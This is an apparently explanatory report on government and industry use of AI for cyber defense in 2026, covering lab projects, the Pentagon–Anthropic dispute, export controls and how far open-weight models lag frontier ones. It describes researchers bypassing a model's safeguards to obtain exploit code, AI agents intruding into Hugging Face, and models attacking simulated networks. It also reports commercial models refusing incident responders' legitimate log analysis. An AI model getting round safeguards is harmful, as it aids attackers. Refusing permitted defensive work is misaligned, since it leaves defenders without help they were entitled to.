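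An AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sends updates to defenders several times a day, according to the laboratory's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (2026). It flags the most urgent threats and maps out likely attacks and ways to stop them. Joseph Aguayo, PNNL's deputy chief information security officer, wants the system to answer the question "What 10 things can I do today to protect my network?" The laboratory uses Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j, to show why speed matters. Attackers made more than a million attempts to exploit it within 72 hours of its disclosure.

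The laboratory calls the early results "promising" and says that staff identify the most pressing threats sooner, but it gives no figures for time saved or attacks stopped. It is also unclear how regularly the team uses MERU. Mahantesh Halappanavar, who led the research, told SIGNAL Media that the "next main thing" was to deploy it in production and have people use it regularly, so MERU was probably still in a working trial at that point.

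#### Whether MERU needs an outside model

Most of MERU can probably run without a commercial model. Defenders can search the graph with an ordinary database query language. Fewer than 1% of vulnerabilities had a recorded link to a specific attack, so the researchers originally fine-tuned BERT and T5, two older language models that anyone can download, to fill in the missing links.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *New AI Model Aims to Plug Key Gap in Cybersecurity Readiness* (2023) reports the models matched vulnerabilities to the right weaknesses with up to 87% accuracy, and weaknesses to attack patterns with up to 80%. If the errors are independent, both links would be correct at most about 70% of the time (0.87 × 0.80 = 0.696). The current version may be more accurate, but an analyst would still want to check an inferred path from vulnerability to attack pattern before acting on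 it.

MERU also lets staff ask questions in plain English, using a language model that PNNL hasn't named. If the model belongs to a vendor, losing access to it would make MERU less convenient to use, but the graph and ordinary searches would still work.

A classified project could copy the public databases into its network and keep its private graph there, without disclosing what software it runs. It would first need an accurate inventory of its machines. It would also have to import updates often, because MERU can't flag a threat that isn't in its data yet. Aguayo cautions against adding too many low-quality sources, which can make the system slower and less accurate.

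### Plans for the power grid

MERU helps people set priorities, while Sandia wants to build AI that detects and responds to attacks on the power grid. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office is funding four Sandia-led projects through the Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS) program. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, published in August 2026, describes the projects' goals.

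- CyPhyAI would combine data from computer networks with physical measurements, then recommend a response or carry it out automatically.
- CALYPSO would detect attacks and explain their causes to human operators, with an estimate of its own confidence. It would run on small computers near the grid equipment.
- STAISYS would create simulated energy systems to test how well AI tools in the grid withstand attacks.
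- GANDALF would use language models to detect and locate unusual activity in the grid. The team also plans to measure how often the models make things up.

CyPhyAI is meant to find connections between activity on a power grid's computer network and changes in its electrical equipment, and to coordinate the response. For example, someone might log into a substation from an unfamiliar computer at night, and a circuit breaker might open a minute later. Each event could have an ordinary explanation, such as a technician working late, but the two together are more suspicious. A system that monitors only network traffic or only electrical measurements would miss the connection. If CyPhyAI acts automatically, a false alarm could cut off electricity, which is a more serious version of the risk the Army faces with Project Griffin.

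These projects are funded plans, and Sandia hasn't reported any results from them. It also hasn't said which language models GANDALF will use. CALYPSO may depend less on a vendor's remote service because it is supposed to run on local equipment.

In related research on protecting AI models themselves, Los Alamos National Laboratory has described a way to detect attacks that rely on changes too small for a person to notice. The method is for models that process both text and images. It would help a project that uses such models, but it doesn't defend the rest of the network.

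### OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer

A laboratory can also persuade a vendor to install a commercial model on the laboratory's own computer. The laboratory then doesn't have to use a remote service or train a model itself.

Los Alamos moved Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, to a classified network in 2025, and by August it was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced the agreement in January 2025 and said that OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the installation.

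This is the clearest public example of a commercial model on a classified government computer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had been in a top secret environment since 2024, but Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes that deployment as a test of whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information, not as a service for laboratory staff.

There is little evidence that anyone uses the model on Venado for cyber defense. Los Alamos lists research on aging plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among the model's uses. The original aims included protecting the national power grid, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, but the laboratories have published no results from such work. They could be using the model to look for flaws in their own software without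 disclosing it.

The model could do some of this work, since RoboDuck used it to help write proofs of vulnerability in DARPA's contest. In principle, a laboratory could connect OSS-CRS to a model on its own computers and search classified code without sending any of it to a vendor. No laboratory has announced doing this.

A laboratory that installs an OpenAI model locally still depends on the company for newer ones, although OpenAI probably can't switch the model off remotely if the network is isolated. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o3, and it is unclear whether Venado has received any of them. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says new projects will need separate agreements. The companies and laboratories have not disclosed what the installation costs, whether OpenAI can demand the model back, or whether the model refuses security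 requests.

The vendor also takes a risk, because anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without permission. A US weapons laboratory can reduce that risk because its buildings are guarded and its staff hold security clearances.

### Livermore's separate routes for open and secret data

Livermore gives its researchers several ways to use language models, depending on how sensitive their data is. They can access commercial models, including OpenAI's, through a managed service called LivAI. The laboratory has also offered Claude to about 10,000 staff, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. For classified work, it runs open-weight models on its own machines.

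| Service | Models | Most sensitive data allowed | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LivAI | Commercial models | Controlled unclassified information | $500 per user each year, with more on request |
| LLamaMe | Open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral | Classified data, in the Secure zone | No extra charge; 20 requests a minute by default |
| Self-hosting | Models the user downloads, after approval | Depends on the machine and the approval | The user manages the software and needs dedicated computing time |

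The conditions come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's user guide. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a presentation by a member of the laboratory's computing staff, also shows the locally hosted models in the classified zone.

Livermore set these limits for general research, and they would be tight for large-scale vulnerability discovery. The standard $500 limit per user would have covered less than 2% of what Atlantis spent on models in the contest final. On LLamaMe, a single agent that sends a request every three seconds would reach the limit. A system with several agents would need a higher limit or its own machines.

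An open-weight model needs vetting before it can be used on a government network. The Energy Department bans DeepSeek's models from its systems, and Livermore's guide warns that other models may have been trained on a banned model's output. Staff also have to check the model's files, because some formats can run hidden code when a user loads the model. Team Atlanta's patching tool for open-weight models supports DeepSeek, but an Energy Department laboratory would have to use the tool with another model.

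Westlund lists coding assistance among the uses of Livermore's AI services, but not vulnerability discovery or network defense. A coding assistant can still help a programmer notice an unchecked buffer, so the locally hosted models may already be improving security slightly.

The three weapons laboratories have also begun training their own model. Their prototype uses federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares what the model has learned instead of the data. Sandia Lab News quotes program director Si Hammond as saying that the NNSA would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. The project is a pilot for national security work in general, and the laboratories have not said they plan to use the model for cyber defense.

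## When access to commercial models was cut or refused in 2026

The weapons laboratories' own model is still a prototype, and most of the programs described so far use a commercial model for at least part of their work. In 2026, defenders lost access to such models in three ways. The Pentagon banned one vendor, the Commerce Department put export controls on two models, and vendors' safety filters blocked the investigation of a break-in.

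### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

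Negotiations failed, and on March 3, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Paganini (2026) notes in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* that the government had previously used that label only for foreign companies suspected of helping spies.

Hegseth relied on two laws. Each sends challenges to a different court, and the two courts disagreed.

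| Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in Northern California | Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation in March and ruled against the government on August 27 |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington | The judges refused to pause the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on September 25 |

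The designation under section 4713 has been in force since the spring, so news reports that a judge blocked the blacklisting in March are only partly right.

That law lets an agency head bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. In practice, contractors cannot use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April. A company that wanted to sell the Army a Claude-based network-defense agent for Project Griffin would probably have to switch to another vendor's model and retest the agent. It could still sell the original version to a hospital or a civilian agency.

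The other designation, under section 3252, was narrower than it sounded. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It said they could also use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. These assurances concerned that designation, so contractors can't safely assume they also apply to the one still in force.

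### Can a vendor's control over its model be a security risk?

The government first argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to models it had installed on military systems and could interfere with them. By August it had backed away from this claim. Nobody disputed that Anthropic has no such access once a model is in a national security system, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin concluded that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

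The appeals court accepted a version of the argument that doesn't require a backdoor. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude before delivering it, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also argued over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The Pentagon therefore couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed.

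Upgrades make this problem harder to solve. Katsas pointed out at the May hearing that the military will soon need newer models, very different from its current ones, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Even if an agency tests the model it has, the vendor can add restrictions to the next one.

Anthropic replied that Congress wrote the law to stop hostile states and saboteurs, and that it is an American company that stated its terms openly. The law covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive.

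Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion by deception, and warned that the majority's reading would make any contractor a security risk if it was willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar objection.

Anthropic's lawyer also argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have addressed the Pentagon's own use of Claude, but not contractors' use of it on military work.

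The government is reasonably concerned that a model can refuse an urgent task because of how its vendor trained it, and that a state project may have no quick way to change that. But this concern applies to every commercial model. OpenAI's public models also refuse much security work, so replacing Anthropic with OpenAI would leave the Pentagon with the same kind of risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of early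 December, it appears not to have decided on Anthropic's request.

### What the ban did to defense cyber work

There is no public account of a military cyber defense project that stopped because of the designation. Contractors may have changed models without announcing it, so the lack of reports doesn't prove the ban was harmless.

The NSA, which is part of the department that imposed the ban, was using Mythos Preview by April. In June, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours, as Paganini reports, citing *The Economist*. This account is secondhand, but the people in it are named, and it goes further than that of an anonymous official, who told the Associated Press only that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems.

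It is unclear how the NSA could legally keep using the model. The department may have made an exception, or the arrangement may not have been a contract that the designation covers.

The designation does not bind civilian agencies, and CISA later scanned federal code with Mythos. But the dispute may have discouraged other agencies. One of the people who complained about the lack of White House guidance believed there was a "general prohibition" on new dealings with Anthropic. President Trump's separate order did cover civilian agencies, but it had been on hold since March.

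### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Pentagon's ban restricted one group of customers, but the Commerce Department's export order in June led Anthropic to cut off everyone. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, required a license before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly, so it switched off both models.

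On June 26, the department exempted a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

| Who | What they lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers worldwide | Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 |
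| Approved US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Mythos 5 | June 12 to 26, or slightly longer while Anthropic restored their access |
| Other partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Some were still waiting on June 30 |
| Some parts of the NSA | Mythos 5 | Unknown; they had lost access by June 24 |
| CISA | Apparently nothing, because it used the older Mythos Preview | Not applicable |

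At least some government defenders therefore lost access to a model, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its other models were unaffected. A team using Fable 5 to look for flaws could have switched the same evening to Claude Opus 4.8 or to another company's model.

No defender has published a measurement of the harm caused by the interruption. It was a fairly mild test of defenders' dependence on the models, because both were only three days old and few teams could have built much around them. The same order would do more damage if it covered a model that an agency had used for a year.

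#### The report behind the order

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so the government had reason to fear that a bypass could give anyone Mythos's ability to find and exploit zero-days.

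Anthropic said the bypass had exposed nothing so powerful. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but an outside expert who had received the report from the company, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

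The dispute left customers with a model that was less useful for security than the one they had lost. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws, which is exactly what a defender would ask for. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8.

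#### Whether it could happen again

Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the department's authority.

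If the department does have this power, it could interrupt access to any vendor's model in the same way. A US project that employs foreign scientists would be especially exposed, because even a vendor that can check nationality would have to exclude those scientists. In July, two members of Congress also proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm. Aspen Digital argues that organizations now need continuity plans that assume they will lose access to frontier models.

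### Hugging Face and the refused log files

Hugging Face had to make such a plan during an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company through its system for processing datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the company's machines. From there, the agents stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend.

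Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Some had done real damage and others were decoys, and reading them all by hand would have taken days. The investigators first tried frontier models through the vendors' remote services, but the vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

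The disclosure didn't name the models, but a later Hugging Face report did. The company had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the models treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. For example, an investigator who finds a scrambled command in the log needs to know what it does, but the model has to unscramble a working attack to explain it.

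Fable 5 had returned with its stricter classifier about two weeks earlier. Hugging Face doesn't say whether that classifier caused Fable 5's refusal, and Opus refused too.

#### What GLM-5.2 achieved

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. According to noze, they used a compressed version, which needs less memory than the original. With its help, they

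- reconstructed the order of events
- extracted the traces that show which systems an intruder has reached
- listed the credentials that the attacker had touched, so that staff could replace them
- separated the real damage from the decoys.

Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days, but it published no error rate and no comparison with what Opus or Fable would have done without the refusals. The analysis was still good enough for the team to use during a real emergency, which made the weaker model more useful in this case than the stronger one that refused.

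The success was in reading logs and does not show how well GLM-5.2 finds zero-days or writes correct patches, which are measured separately. The model also did not stop the attack. According to Aspen Digital, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The company first credited AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the break-in, but noze reports that it admitted in a later timeline that nobody connected the individual alerts during the attack.

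Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials mentioned in the log within the company's systems. For a classified project, this could matter more than avoiding refusals, because the log of an intrusion into a secret network would probably be secret too. A special vendor account, like the one OpenAI offers vetted defenders, might prevent many refusals, but the project would still have to send its data to the vendor.

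Hugging Face was unusually well prepared for the switch because its business is distributing open-weight models, so it had the expertise and hardware to run one. A state project that trains AI would probably have both, but a rural water utility would not. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a local model before they need it. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

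A US government project might not be allowed to prepare GLM-5.2 for emergencies, or could lose permission to use it after doing so. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-source models in mid-July, according to Aspen Digital, and the Energy Department already bans DeepSeek's models.

### Microsoft's MDASH

Vendors have also tried to make access easier for government defenders. In September 2026, Microsoft began offering a preview of MDASH in its government cloud (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). In MDASH, several AI agents work together to look for software flaws and check which are exploitable. In the image parser example, they would have to find the missing length check, then determine whether an overlong name lets an attacker do harm.

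The tool deals with some of the five restrictions on commercial models better than others.

| Restriction | With MDASH |
|---|---|
| The vendor chooses its customers | Remains, because only selected agencies and partners can use the preview |
| The government bans a vendor | Remains, and a ban could apply to Microsoft or to any company whose model MDASH uses |
| An export order interrupts service | Probably less severe, because it is easier to check nationality in a small group of government users |
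| The model refuses security work | Mostly removed for finding and testing flaws, since the tool exists to do that |
| The network has no outside connection | Remains, because MDASH is a cloud service |

MDASH should help most with the fourth restriction, especially at the proof stage. But it is a tool for examining software, so it probably would not have helped Hugging Face read its log.

A government cloud may also make it easier for an agency to get permission to upload sensitive but unclassified code. A project on an isolated network would need Microsoft to install the whole system there, including the models. Microsoft has relevant experience, since it worked with OpenAI on the plan to put a model on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer. Even after installation, the project would depend on Microsoft for new versions of the tool, and possibly on a second company for its model.

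## Can open-weight models run in-house fill the gap?

A project that can't get a vendor to install a commercial model can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Hugging Face did this when it needed to read its attacker's log. Finding and fixing flaws in a large codebase is harder, and security researchers disagree about how good a model has to be to do it.

One view is that the agent scaffold and the expertise built into it matter most, so a modest model is enough. A state project with good engineers would then lose little by giving up frontier models. The other view is that results depend mainly on the model, so good engineering can make up for only part of the loss.

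### AISLE's tests of small models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it presented several old flaws that the model had found in well-tested software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on two of these flaws. Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI-based vulnerability discovery, concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model."

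The first flaw was in the operating system FreeBSD, which copies a credential from a network message into a 128-byte buffer. Other data already fills 40 of those bytes, and the credential can be 400 bytes long, so up to 312 bytes are written past the end of the buffer. The image parser described earlier has the same kind of flaw. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

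However, Fort gave each model the one function that contained the flaw and explained that the length came from the network. In the image parser example, this would be like showing someone the few lines that copy the photographer's name, telling them that a stranger chooses the name, and asking what could go wrong. The models also had no tools, so they could not search the code or run it. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound because a real search starts from a full codebase without hints. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search to the right function, but he didn't test whether a small model could do the narrowing.

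The second flaw had been in OpenBSD, a related operating system, for 27 years. Computers number the data they send, and OpenBSD works out which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other. If the numbers are about two billion apart, the subtraction overflows and gives the wrong order. An attacker can use this to pass two checks that should never both succeed. Fort's prompts included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior", which points almost directly at the mistake. Even so, only gpt-oss-120b gave the full explanation.

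| Open-weight model | FreeBSD flaw | Recognized the repaired FreeBSD code as safe | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Found | 3 of 3 times | Explained fully |
| Kimi K2 | Found | 0 of 3 | Explained partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | Found | 0 of 3 | Dismissed the real cause |
| Qwen3 32B | Found | 2 of 3 | Called the code secure |
| gpt-oss-20b | Found | 0 of 3 | Missed |

Fort added the test in the third column after a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired function and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this with seven models, and 13 of their 19 answers were false alarms. The usual argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length variable's type doesn't allow negative values.

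False alarms like these would be a serious problem in a full search. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw. A model that finds all ten but also flags 5% of the safe functions produces about 500 false reports, so only one report in 51 is real. The models in Fort's test had much higher false-alarm rates than 5%, although a freshly repaired function is unusually hard to judge because it looks so much like the flawed one. If a flaw causes a crash, the scaffold can require a PoV and discard reports that don't produce one. A missing permission check causes no crash, so a person would have to read those reports.

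Rankings also changed from task to task. The otherwise reliable gpt-oss-120b reported a critical flaw in a short Java program that discards the attacker's input. A project should therefore test candidate models on its own code rather than rely on a general ranking.

AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion because it markets models that customers control themselves, as it does in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*. AISLE has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including OpenSSL. But it used a range of models, some of them Anthropic's, and Fort doesn't say how many of the flaws an open-weight model found. The record shows that AISLE's system works, but not that it would work as well with only a small model.

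### Niels Provos's replication

The security engineer Niels Provos used a scaffold to reproduce some of Mythos's findings with older models, according to Aspen Digital. This supports the view that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model. However, his models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are commercial models that neither an isolated project nor a defense contractor working under the Pentagon's ban could use.

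His result may still be relevant to such a project, because by June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short security tasks. Someone could try his scaffold with GLM-5.2 or a newer open-weight model. Reproducing a known finding is also easier than making a new one, because the person searching knows there is something to find.

### Team Atlanta's 2026 rerun

The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Team Atlanta's February 2026 test, described earlier, in which coding agents tried to repair the contest's 63 planted flaws. The ten configurations combined four ready-made agent frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub, with five commercial models. The best configuration repaired about 45 flaws correctly and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for the 2025 baseline, which ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

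The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly improved results, while switching frameworks usually changed the result by only a few patches. With some models, GitHub's Copilot did better than the model developer's own framework.

Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once because people had to read every patch, so a difference of two or three patches could be luck. The increase from 33 to 45 is too large to dismiss as luck, but the baseline also used an older version of Claude Code, so the newer models may not account for all of it. None of the ten configurations used an open-weight model.

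All four frameworks were also mature products that let a model search the code and try again after a failed test, so comparing them can't show how much worse a model would do without one.

Fort and Team Atlanta also tested different tasks. Fort's models had to spot a mistake in a single function, while Team Atlanta's agents were given a crash and had to find and fix its cause. Neither experiment compared a modest model in an excellent scaffold with a frontier model in a basic one on a whole codebase, which is the comparison that would be most useful to a state project.

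Results from the contest suggest that a good scaffold can probably make up for a small difference between models but not a large one. In Team Atlanta's tests on Java flaws, better instructions helped far more than switching between strong models. But FuzzingBrain produced fewer than half as many patches with the much weaker GPT-4o as with Claude Sonnet 4.

### How far behind open-weight models are

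In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models at cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as analyzing a compiled program or exploiting a website. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best models from February.

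The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than these results suggest.

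In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found an even smaller gap on tasks closer to a defender's work. GLM-5.2 was on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

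#### Kimi K3

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
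| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |

The browser flaws were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 made progress on many of them, for example by reproducing a crash, but it never gained full control. A reproducible crash is often enough for a defender to start writing a patch, so the last row probably makes Kimi K3 look weaker for defensive work than it is. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

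#### Newer models

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. In Z.ai's own results, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined several tests for the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models overall, despite its lead on CyberGym.

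The newest official result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was again about four or five months. On one of the networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, that is effectively a tie.

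Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, as AISI had reported a week earlier in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The model had to find its own way into the network because AISI had not planted one. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model had its safeguards off, faced no human defenders and got a head start from a setup error. Still, the newer models are a real advance, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. An open-weight model could probably match their result by mid-2027 if the lag between open-weight and closed models stays the same.

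### What a four-to-seven-month lag means

One way to express the lag is by the length of task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

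If a model is behind by L months, the best model can handle tasks longer by a factor of 2^(L/3.6).

- For a lag of four months, the factor is 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2.
- For a lag of seven months, it is 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.9.

METR's top figure for public models is a 27-hour task completed half the time. If the best model performs at that level, an open-weight model could manage a task of about 7 to 12 hours.

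A government project may have a longer lag because its staff have to vet and install each new model. If that takes three months, the total lag becomes seven to ten months and the factor becomes 3.9 to 6.9.

These numbers may not apply to cyber defense. METR didn't measure security work, which may improve at a different speed. If the doubling time there were five months, a lag of four to seven months would give a factor of only 1.7 to 2.6. Progress in cyberattacks also comes in jumps. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

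The size of the gap also depends heavily on the measure. In the evaluation of Kimi K3, the best American models got 1.7 times as far through the simulated attack as Kimi K3 did, but completed it six or seven times as often. On the browser flaws, they had 20 successes and Kimi K3 had none.

Finally, defenders can divide much of their work into short tasks. A scaffold can have a model read one function at a time, write one harness or check one patch, and a fuzzer can run for days without a model. A model limited to seven-hour tasks may be adequate for these jobs. It is more likely to fail on flaws that involve many parts of a system, like the five-step attack that AISI found in its own cloud platform.

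### Hardware and upkeep

The best open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 3,000 gigabytes, so holding them would require 38 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would reduce this to 19 processors but might make the model worse. Neither figure includes the additional memory the model needs while running. Jefferson Lab's service for open-weight models, described earlier, has four such processors.

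A project that trains advanced AI probably has thousands of processors and could spare 38, but a smaller agency would have to buy them. If most of the cost is fixed, a team that uses its machines one day a week pays about seven times as much per search as a team that uses them every day.

AISI's cost comparison looks better for open-weight models. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. But these figures use the developers' advertised prices for their remote services, and a project that runs the model itself could spend more or less.

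Continuous network monitoring is harder to afford than code search. The security company Sophos argues that processing billions of events with a large language model takes so much hardware that many companies can't do it. It recommends small, specialized models for much of this work. Sophos sells security products, but its argument is consistent with the Army's concern about token costs in Project Griffin.

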